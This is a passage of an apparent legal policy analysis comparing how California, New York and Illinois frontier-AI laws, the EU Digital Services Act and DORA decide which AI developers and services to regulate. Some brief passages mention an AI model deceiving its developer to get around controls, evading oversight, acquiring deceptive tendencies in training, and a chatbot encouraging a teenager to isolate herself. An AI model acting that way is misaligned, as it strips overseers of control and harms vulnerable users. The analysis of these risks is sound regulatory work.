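This score would still measure only what happens if A's services fail. A developer that trained a model as capable as M but sold it to nobody would score zero, although a thief who copied the model could use it to attack all 300 banks. The AI Act's compute threshold would flag that model, but it doesn't measure how many banks depend on a model.

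## California, New York and Illinois: covering large AI developers

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use both the model and the firm to define who bears their main duties. These fall on a company that has trained a model above a compute threshold and whose corporate group earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The laws are so alike that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in those states as well as nationwide.

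### Who counts as a large frontier developer

The definitions in AGORA's archived text of *California SB 53* (2025) build on one another. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Its affiliates are the companies that control it, that it controls, or that share a controlling owner with it.

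New York's RAISE Act originally applied only if the compute had also cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), dropped the cost test and adopted the wording of California's definitions. Illinois uses the same two numbers.

Revenue counts whatever its source. A small laboratory controlled by a carmaker with sales of $50 billion becomes a large frontier developer as soon as it begins training a big enough model, but an independent laboratory that has raised $5 billion from investors and sold almost nothing does not. The test also lags, so a developer whose sales jump from $300 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 isn't "large" until January 2028.

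Fine-tuning adds to the compute total. A developer that trains a model with 7×10²⁵ operations and later applies two rounds of reinforcement learning of 2×10²⁵ each has used 1.1×10²⁶, and so has a frontier model. In California and New York, a person becomes a frontier developer only if that person "has used, or intends to use" enough compute. A firm that adds 9×10²⁵ operations to another company's model of 2×10²⁶ therefore seems not to be a frontier developer, although it has used 45 per cent as much compute as the original training and would be a provider under the EU's one-third test.

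The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, leaves out that phrase. It refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", and those specifications include the original training run. Read literally, the text might cover someone who only lightly fine-tunes a frontier model. The drafters were more likely shortening a clumsy sentence than trying to cover everyone who modifies a model.

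### What the developer owes

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment on 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement to the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
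| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty for breaching the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary, gives the New York dates, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the Illinois dates.

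The main duty in all three states is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". This document must explain how the developer handles ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security, incident response and internal governance. California's bill prescribed no particular standards for these matters, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. A developer therefore sets its own rules and breaks the law if it doesn't follow them, which gives it a reason to promise little. But it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise.

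A "catastrophic risk" is narrowly defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft; or evading the control of its developer or user.

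By the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, a large developer must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and outside evaluators' role in them. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold owes a much shorter report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses. It must also report incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. But the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) shows that California's civil penalty for breaking these rules applies only to large developers. New York and Illinois limit their penalties in the same way. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2 per cent of a large developer's revenue.

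All three laws cover internal use more clearly than the AI Act does, and a developer can have duties under them for a model it never releases. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing or storing a model. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally, normally every three months.

Under the state laws, the theft of a model's parameters is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A developer that discovers a foreign intelligence service has copied its best model may therefore not have to report it. The European Commission, by contrast, treats a leak of parameters as a serious incident in itself. Only one category of incident in the state laws requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around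 controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 2028, an independent auditor must examine each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, and must assess its internal controls. The engrossed bill bars either party from having a financial interest in the other. It also requires the auditor to assess the developer's "designation and empowerment" of responsible senior staff. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. An auditor could still find that a developer complied fully by following a poor framework.

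New York and Illinois will each publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The developers' customers will then know which suppliers consider themselves covered. European customers can't yet get this information from the Commission.

### A model trigger with duties on the firm

A developer is covered because of one model, but many of its duties concern how it runs the company. It must have governance practices that ensure it follows its framework, protect model parameters from insiders as well as outsiders, and, in California and Illinois, give employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers.

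The framework covers the developer's "frontier models", not everything the firm does, and the definition of catastrophic risk also refers to a frontier model. Suppose a large developer has one model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and also runs hundreds of copies of a model trained with 10²⁵, which together could hack into a power company. Its framework must deal with the larger model but can ignore the copies of the smaller one.

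California's whistleblower rules are broader because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any "foundation model", with no compute threshold. They would protect an employee responsible for assessing such risks from retaliation for warning the state's attorney general about the small models, even though the employer's framework need not mention those models. The Illinois bill uses the narrower definition throughout, and New York's amended act has no whistleblower section.

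### The argument for starting with the firm

Ball and Ramakrishnan would change the trigger itself. They do not object to proxies in general, since legislatures use them constantly, but they argue that training compute is becoming a worse one. Their main evidence is OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, and it did better on many tasks when it had longer to reason, though the extra reasoning does not count as training compute. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many of the leading models in mathematics and coding, and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Within a few months its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

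The three state laws also leave unclear which compute counts. They mention neither synthetic training data nor failed experiments, both of which the European Commission's guidelines address. If a developer uses 9×10²⁵ operations for training and 2×10²⁵ to generate private training data, its total is 1.1×10²⁶ under the EU's method. Under the state laws it might be 9×10²⁵, which would leave the developer uncovered. Ball and Ramakrishnan warned that states with similar thresholds could reach different answers about whether the same model is covered.

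The hardest case for the state laws is a model that helps to design its successor. Suppose a frontier model discovers a much more efficient architecture, and its developer uses this to train an equally capable model with 5×10²⁵ operations. The new model's own compute is below the threshold. The laws have no rule for tracing its descent from the first model, and a workable one seems difficult to write. If the developer keeps its earlier frontier model, it may remain covered, but its framework need not apply to the new one.

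Legislators who attach duties to models must also decide when a model is new. The European Commission uses the pre-training run to decide this, but the three states leave much of the decision to the developer, whose framework must explain how it determines whether a modification is substantial enough to report. This approach is flexible, but it lets developers help set the limits of their own duty.

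Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered firm to report regularly on major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or offers. Between reports, the firm would also have to disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, whether it called the result a new model, an update or a product. The states' quarterly summaries on internal use are already somewhat similar, since they are due on a schedule, regardless of releases.

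Finally, Ball and Ramakrishnan describe dangers that no test of a single model would find. These include poorly guarded training methods, saboteurs on the staff, a developer that quietly abolishes an internal safety body, and one that uses a powerful model alongside its other models and systems to trade on financial markets. They also ask why hundreds of small models working in parallel should worry a regulator less than one large model. They compare a developer with a bank, where a failure in the firm's processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight, whereas a medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes riskier because of something its manufacturer does later.

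The state laws address some of these dangers. If a developer's published framework includes its safety body, the developer would have to change the framework if it abolished that body, and would be in breach if it simply stopped following the framework. But the security requirement covers "unreleased model weights", meaning parameters, so it would not apply to the theft of a training method alone.

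Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulating uses would not solve these problems either, because a model may acquire a tendency to deceive during training, and its users have little ability to detect it. They also think such rules can be more burdensome. HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025, might have required a small firm to write an impact assessment if it advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement. That example depends on the bill's very broad definition of "decision", which a better bill could narrow. Users' difficulty in assessing a model is more fundamental, and bank C has the same difficulty with the agent it bought.

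### One billion dollars or 10²⁶ operations

In their paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan give an illustrative trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year on a defined category of AI research and development, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The category includes work to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, with the aim of matching or exceeding ordinary human reasoning across many tasks. They also suggest variations, such as counting only spending on compute.

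*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) gives arguments for and against compute thresholds. Compute is easy to estimate before training, verifiable by outsiders and difficult to manipulate. It also tracks performance more closely than the number of parameters or the amount of data does. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a rule based on compute can easily fail to serve its purpose.

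A spending trigger would track capability less directly, because money has to be turned into compute, staff and ideas before it produces any capability. It would also be harder to verify, because companies already calculate their revenue but would have to work out which salaries, data-centre costs and failed projects belonged to the new category of research. The defenders of compute triggers have the better case on measurement.

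Ball and Ramakrishnan have a good reply: the trigger only needs to identify the firms worth watching, and the duties can then cover risk wherever it arises inside them. A mistake about one model's compute matters less if the regulator is already examining the developer's other models. They add that legislators can follow changes in corporate spending more easily than changes in training methods. That seems right, though the $1 billion figure would also need updating if spending that much became common.

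Both kinds of threshold become outdated. When better methods let a developer reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, the model may fall below 10²⁶ operations and cost less than $1 billion. But leading firms tend to spend such savings on more research, so a spending trigger would probably still identify them, though it would be no better than a compute threshold at identifying their imitators.

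California's legislators tried two ways of dealing with this in SB 1047. Bullock and colleagues describe a May 2024 version that would have kept efficient models inside the law by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The final version replaced this test with a $100 million cost floor, which would have exempted cheaper models. SB 53 has neither provision, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature.

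A law could avoid proxies by directly naming the dangerous capabilities that trigger regulation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are wary of this because researchers still disagree about how to measure such capabilities, and because developers would have a reason not to look for them if finding one made them subject to regulation.

The next table compares the triggers for four invented firms, all above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

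| Firm | Largest model (operations) | Group revenue last year | AI research spending per year | State laws | $1 billion trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 4×10²⁵ | $2 billion | Unknown | Not covered | Depends on the budget |
| Start-up E | 3×10²⁶ | $50 million | $600 million | Covered, with the lighter duties | Not covered |
| Laboratory F | 9×10²⁵ | $3 billion | $4 billion | Not covered | Covered |
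| Small firm H | 8×10²⁵ | $30 million | $100 million | Not covered | Not covered |

E is the strongest example against Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument, and F is the strongest example for it, since F could be running thousands of capable models that each fall just short of the state threshold.

### Splitting up the company

One of the two objections Ball and Ramakrishnan raise to their own proposal is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies so that none exceeds the limit. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, including the tests of common control used in banking law. Few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to hide one would be easy to notice.

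The state laws handle this well for revenue, because of the affiliate rule, but less completely for compute. Suppose F trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and gives it to a sister company, which adds 3×10²⁵. The finished model took 1.2×10²⁶ operations, but neither company used more than 10²⁶ itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which should cover the pair. SB 53's definitions for these duties include no such clause, so California might have to rely on the general doctrines that Ball and Ramakrishnan mention.

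Control is a more awkward limit, because a technology company might own 30 per cent of a laboratory, supply all its chips and sell its models without legally controlling it. The laboratory's revenue would then be counted on its own. Under a spending trigger, somebody would also have to decide whether to count discounted chips at the price paid or at their full value. These arrangements need not be attempts at evasion, so a rule against bad faith wouldn't resolve either problem.

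### Dangerous models from small firms

The more serious objection is that if highly dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, rules for the biggest spenders will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest a separate regime if only a few smaller firms build such models, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure if many do. They think strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty, and doubt such controls would work without close international coordination. They still think the leading developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those firms first.

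California's legislature expressed the same worry in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The compute threshold already covers E despite its tiny revenue. But E owes only the lighter duties, which carry no civil penalty, and H owes nothing.

A mixed trigger would handle these firms better than a compute or spending threshold alone. It could cover any developer that passes either threshold, with lighter duties for small firms and penalties that apply to every covered developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan list such either-or triggers as an option. They also describe a law that identifies firms by a model and then regulates their conduct as a sensible intermediate step, which is close to what the three states have done. H would still not be covered,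 and probably wouldn't be under any threshold that exempts most start-ups.

### Firms A, B and C in the three states

Firm A trained its model M with enough compute to put it in the EU's systemic-risk class, but that amount is only 40 per cent of the states' threshold, so A is not a frontier developer there. Its $2 billion in revenue doesn't change this, because the revenue threshold applies only to firms that have passed the compute threshold. A could bring M over the states' compute threshold by training it further, but this would take more than 6×10²⁵ additional operations, one and a half times the original total.

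If A instead starts training a new model, P, with a planned 2×10²⁶ operations, it immediately becomes a frontier developer, and the previous year's revenue makes it a large one. If training starts in March 2028, the Illinois audit requirement begins 90 days later.

Under the $1 billion trigger, A's revenue doesn't determine whether it is covered either. If A spends half of its $2 billion on qualifying research, it is exactly at the limit and isn't covered, but it is covered if it spends 51 per cent. It could also exceed the limit with no revenue by spending investors' money. If it spent $900 million last year but plans to spend $1.1 billion this year, it is already covered, even before it trains anything new.

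Integrator B has used only 5×10²⁴ operations, so it has no duties as a frontier developer, even if it replaces M with P in its agent. Bank C and firm D have none either. Any duties these laws impose concerning the agent would therefore fall on A, and only for catastrophic risks from P.

Suppose a criminal takes over the agent and uses it, with no human oversight, to steal $4 million from each of the 300 banks. The $1.2 billion total meets the threshold only if the thefts count as one incident. If the agent instead sends the same sums to the wrong accounts by mistake, the loss is as large but probably isn't theft, so it falls outside the definition. If the fault lies in D's small model and P did not materially contribute, the laws expressly exclude the harm, so they require nobody to guard against it in advance.

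### If Congress acts

Levi and colleagues report that the Trump administration has strongly opposed state laws that regulate AI developers. Illinois still enacted one, SB 315, in July 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed it, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had so far been unwilling, according to the Daily Herald.

California and New York may let developers meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require copies of the reports. The engrossed Illinois bill would let a developer satisfy the whole act by complying with federal rules, but only if those rules also require comparable independent audits. A federal law that covered only incident reporting could therefore replace the reporting rules in California and New York but leave Illinois's in place.

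Congress could also override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress did this without creating duties of its own, these laws would not require A to publish a framework, report an incident or admit an auditor when it trained P. A would still have duties under EU law if it sold P in the EU.

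## The EU Digital Services Act: designating a service by its users

The Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines that reach 45 million monthly EU users, whatever technology they run on. A model's training compute, by contrast, does not change with the number of people who use it. In August 2026 the European Commission applied the DSA's user threshold to an AI chatbot for the first time, designating ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.

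### Forty-five million users of one service

The threshold is a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population rises or falls by at least 5 per cent from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) found that the population had grown by only 2.7 million and concluded that the threshold was well calibrated. The Commission may revisit its conclusions, partly because of generative AI, in a wider evaluation due by November 2027.

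Providers must publish average user numbers for each of their services at least every six months, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. A company with five platforms of 20 million users each therefore has no platform above the designation threshold, even if together they reach 100 million people. The Basel Committee scores whole banking groups to prevent this kind of result.

The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider of a designation, not when the service passes the threshold. Designation can still come quickly. The Commission designated the shopping site Temu about a year after it opened its European marketplace in April 2023.

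The Commission may also end a designation after a service has had fewer than 45 million users for a full year. It ended the adult site Stripchat's designation in May 2025, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Later revisions to Stripchat's figures showed that it had fallen below the threshold, but the EU's General Court upheld the original designation because the Commission could rely on the figures it had at the time (PYMNTS's *Stripchat Loses EU Court Fight Over Digital Services Act Classification*).

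Every year, the provider of a designated service must assess and reduce the systemic risks that come from the service and its algorithms. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists among these risks illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. The provider must also assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on these risks before launching it. An outside auditor examines the service annually, and researchers vetted by the authorities can request data. The maximum fine is 6 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover.

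A provider can file a risk assessment report and still have assessed the risk inadequately. On 3 December 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta had failed to analyse properly the likelihood and severity of harm from scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* adds that, according to the Commission, the risk had remained largely unchanged across Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest the findings.

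### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI publishes a user count for ChatGPT search (the assistant's online search features). None of the figures below covers ChatGPT as a whole.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

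The first two figures appear in The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, the third in Lorente and Gardhouse's *Between search and platform* (2026), and the fourth in Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The latest figure, from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is more than four times the threshold.

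OpenAI first reported a number of users above the threshold for the six months to September 2025. The Commission designated ChatGPT on 31 August 2026, and the extra duties apply from January 2027, about 15 months after that reporting period ended. Although the number of users was never in doubt, the Commission had to decide what sort of service ChatGPT was, because the threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines.

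The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as saying that ChatGPT is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine" because it responds to prompts and queries, including by searching the web.

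The other category, online platform, covers services that store information for their users and disseminate it to the public. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, points out that platform law includes a safe harbour that protects a company from liability for what its users upload. Classifying ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that its answers were somebody else's content.

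Lorente and Gardhouse want ChatGPT labelled as both a platform and a search engine. Paying customers can create custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for other users to find. This looks like a platform, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether 45 million Europeans use it. Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT works as a search engine even when it answers from its training alone, because it was trained on so much of the web. That seems to stretch the definition too far, since a model answering from its parameters isn't searching any websites. By the same argument, a model on a laptop with no internet connection could be a search engine.

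### Where search ends and conversation begins

Stan gives an example of how narrow the designation may be. Asking ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election should now fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. A user can move from one to the other without leaving the chat or noticing the difference, because ChatGPT automatically determines when to search.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that the decision doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. The Commission has separated a service's functions before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network but not its private messages. But a provider must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as one. The Commission has said that it can investigate the functionalities behind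 ChatGPT and related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether those systems include the chat function.

Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 per cent of queries. If every query had that chance independently, someone who asked ten questions in a month would be 99.8 per cent likely to trigger at least one search and so be counted, although more than half of all answers would involve no search. In practice, some people rarely ask anything that needs the web, and Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the search users as only a slice of ChatGPT's European audience. Still, a person can count towards the threshold because of one search, even if most of their use of the assistant falls outside a narrow reading of the designation.

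OpenAI has to examine the model to assess search, because the model chooses the sources, writes the answer and may add errors that appear on none of the pages it found. The narrow reading matters more for harms that build up in conversation. Suppose a teenager confides in ChatGPT every night for six months and it encourages her to stop seeing her friends. The DSA lists effects on minors and mental well-being as risks to assess, but OpenAI could say that no search took place. Treating the chat as a related system would answer that objection, and it fits better with how people use the product.

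By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had designated the chat function separately or ruled on this argument. OpenAI's first risk assessment under the new duties will have to define which parts of the service it covers.

### Grok inside X

The DSA covers Grok as part of X, a social network that was already a designated platform when it began adding the chatbot in 2024. Users could generate text and images with Grok and ask it for context about posts, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) describes. Because X was already designated, applying the DSA to Grok did not require counting its users or deciding whether it was a search engine. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would also have been different if it had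 been part of a social network, "as Grok is".

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to make sexualised images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 such images of children.

On 26 January 2026 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether it submitted a special risk report before deploying them (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December.

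X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and found that Grok comes in three variants. She concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. She wants the Commission to clarify what counts as a related system, because platforms could otherwise choose which integrated services to report on. That clarification could also affect OpenAI, since the status of ChatGPT's conversations depends partly on the same term.

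The investigation doesn't depend on how capable Grok's model is, because a platform must assess a risky new function even if the model behind it is small and old. But the DSA's extra duties wouldn't apply to a separate website offering the same image tool to 100,000 people. The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools, which took effect in early December, covers that website too, because it prohibits an activity regardless of the provider's size. Vergnolle questions whether new provisions are better than vigorously enforcing existing ones. Enforcement was missing at X, but it would not have brought small sites under the DSA's risk-assessment duties.

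### Who goes uncounted

Suppose a firm spends 5×10²³ FLOP training a modest model, a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and offers it free as a search assistant to 60 million Europeans. It could give all of them the same wrong date for an election. The compute presumption wouldn't apply to the model, while the DSA's user threshold clearly would apply to the assistant. (Annex XIII of the AI Act lets the Commission consider users too, but only as one criterion among several.)

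User numbers are much less informative about a model that people reach indirectly. Developers sell access through programming interfaces, which let another firm's software send requests to the model. OpenAI's published count covers only ChatGPT search, so it leaves out people who use OpenAI's models inside other companies' products. To reach the top tier, each of those products would need to be a platform or search engine with 45 million users of its own, and ordinary business software is neither. A model could serve 200 million people through 20 products without any of those products reaching that tier.

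Agents create another mismatch between user numbers and risk. A person who asks an assistant one question a month adds as much to the average number of users as a person whose agent runs a thousand searches a day, buys things and writes to strangers. Those strangers may be harmed without ever having used the service. If a developer publishes a model's parameters, people can download the model and run it privately. That leaves no service with users to count, even if the model is very good at hacking.

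### Two sets of duties for one assistant

OpenAI has duties under the AI Act for its general-purpose models and under the DSA for ChatGPT. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the two sets of duties "do not map neatly" onto each other. The table compares the strictest class in each law.

| | AI Act: model with systemic risk | DSA: very large service |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | More than 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute | 45 million monthly EU users, then a Commission decision |
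| Risks to assess | Risks specific to the most advanced capabilities | Listed harms to users and society, at any level of capability |
| After a change of model | A new pre-training run starts a new model | The service keeps its designation |
| Outside scrutiny | The AI Office can evaluate the model | Yearly independent audit and data for vetted researchers |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6 per cent of turnover |

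Some risks fall under both laws. If ChatGPT helped a user plan a biological attack, OpenAI would have to deal with the model's capability under the AI Act and with the threat to public security under the DSA. OpenAI could use the same tests and safeguards to meet much of both duties.

Other risks fall under only one of the two laws. The DSA is little help with a model that escapes from a laboratory before release, because there is no consumer service around it. The AI Act's model duties hardly cover how ChatGPT presents advertising or which newspapers it cites. Under the DSA, OpenAI must publish an archive of its advertisements, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that it should assess how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. Researchers at AlgorithmWatch are already using the DSA's data rules to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

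Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit the duplication. When a model is part of a designated platform or search engine, regulators should presume that managing its risks under the DSA also meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks appear that the DSA doesn't cover. This makes sense for OpenAI, which provides both the model and the service. It is harder to apply when one company trains the model and another runs the service, because the service provider's assessment might excuse the model developer from work that only the developer can do.

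### B's consumer service

The consumer version of Integrator B's agent has 50 million monthly users in the EU, 5 million more than the threshold. But the agent moves money on its users' behalf and doesn't search the web or show one user's content to the public, so it is probably neither a search engine nor an online platform. In that case B would owe none of the extra duties, even with 200 million users.

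Suppose B adds web search so that people can compare prices before paying, which makes the service more like ChatGPT. If B counted only the people who search, as OpenAI does, nine in ten of its users would have to search in an average month for it to reach 45 million. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses an assistant that decides for itself when to search, which would immediately put B over the threshold. The choice of method would therefore determine whether B is designated, although it made no difference to ChatGPT's designation.

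B could also become a platform by opening a public gallery where users share payment routines they have written, like custom GPTs. Mixing these routines with its own features wouldn't necessarily keep B from being designated. In September 2025, the General Court upheld the designation of Zalando, an online shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers.

If the Commission designated the consumer service, B could be fined up to $24 million on its revenue of $400 million. B would have to assess the risks of an agent that depends on firm A's model M, and an auditor or researcher might ask for information about M that B has never had. The AI Act requires A to give B some documentation, but A would have no DSA duties for B's service. The version B sells to the 300 banks would remain outside the designation, even though it runs on the same model and could send the same payment to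 the wrong account.

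## Critical suppliers to finance: designating a provider because others depend on it

The DSA probably doesn't cover the agent that integrator B sells to banks, but financial regulators can designate technology suppliers under their own rules. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets them put a supplier under direct oversight because banks, insurers and other financial firms depend on it. Unlike the American nonbank regime, DORA doesn't require the supplier to be a financial firm itself. The United Kingdom has similar rules for what it calls critical third parties. By early December 2026, regulators had designated the largest cloud companies under both the EU and UK rules, but no company whose main business is developing AI models.

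EU financial firms reported 3,383 major technology incidents in 2025, and about 29 per cent of them (roughly 980) originated with third-party providers, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. Regulators worry more about the rare case in which many firms lose the same supplier at once. CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* describes a Google Cloud outage that affected several European financial firms for hours in October 2026, and a Microsoft outage in November that lasted 24 hours.

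### From contract registers to a list of suppliers

DORA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for information and communications technology (ICT). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that the three authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, start from these registers when they decide which suppliers are critical. The law defines ICT services broadly, as digital and data services provided through ICT systems on an ongoing basis, so paid access to an AI model over the internet should qualify.

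The Art of Service's *DORA-Art.31* summarises the four criteria for designation:

- the effect on the financial system if the supplier failed;
- the importance of the financial firms that rely on it;
- whether they rely on it for critical or important functions;
- how easily they could replace it.

Under the implementing rules reproduced by Springlex (2024), the authorities assess the last of these by considering how many rivals the supplier has, whether alternative products exist, and what it would cost to move data and workloads elsewhere. The criteria set no minimum supplier size, so the authorities can designate a small specialist that a score like the Basel Committee's would miss.

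Some suppliers are exempt from designation, including those that serve only their own corporate group or only firms active in a single member state. Advisera's *Article 31* shows that the exemptions also cover financial firms that provide ICT services to other financial firms. If B's consumer version required a payment licence, B would become a financial firm, and the authorities apparently couldn't designate it however many banks relied on its agent. DORA's ordinary rules for financial firms would apply to B instead.

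The authorities published their first list, of 19 companies, on 18 November 2025. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) divides them into cloud companies, data-centre operators, network providers and suppliers of technology made for finance. The 19 include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, London Stock Exchange Group and Tata Consultancy Services, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). The authorities are supposed to publish a list every year, but CNA still described the 2025 list as current on 2 December 2026.

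### What the overseers can demand

One of the three authorities becomes the Lead Overseer for each designated supplier. It can demand documents, investigate, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to the supplier's security or its use of subcontractors. If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a penalty for each day of delay, for up to six months. The daily penalty can be up to 1 per cent of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover. For firm A, with revenue of $2 billion, the maximum would be about $55,000 a day and $10 million in total.

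A supplier can decline a recommendation if it explains why within 60 days, and the overseer can't fine it for declining. As a last resort, national supervisors can then order financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. This threat is serious for a supplier with many rivals, but much less credible against one that 300 banks would need a year to replace, because the order would cause the disruption regulators want to prevent. Overseers therefore have the least power over the suppliers that best fit the fourth criterion.

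Clancy and Pielichata (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators may have limited control over cloud providers even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries. A subsidiary in Dublin can hand over its own records, but engineers at the American parent may make the decisions that determine whether the service stays up.

In a statement of 31 July 2026, the three authorities told financial firms to strengthen their defences against the technology risks that advanced AI models create. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* says the statement imposes no new legal duties on the suppliers of these models. The statement will affect suppliers through their contracts, because DORA requires financial firms to obtain rights to audit a supplier, be told about incidents and terminate the agreement. Bank C would have these rights against B. C has no contract with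 A, so B would have to negotiate with A over anything B promised C about model M.

### The British regime and Parliament's request

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury, usually on a recommendation from financial regulators |
| Test | Four criteria, including how easily firms could replace the supplier | Whether failure or disruption could threaten the stability of the financial system, or confidence in it |
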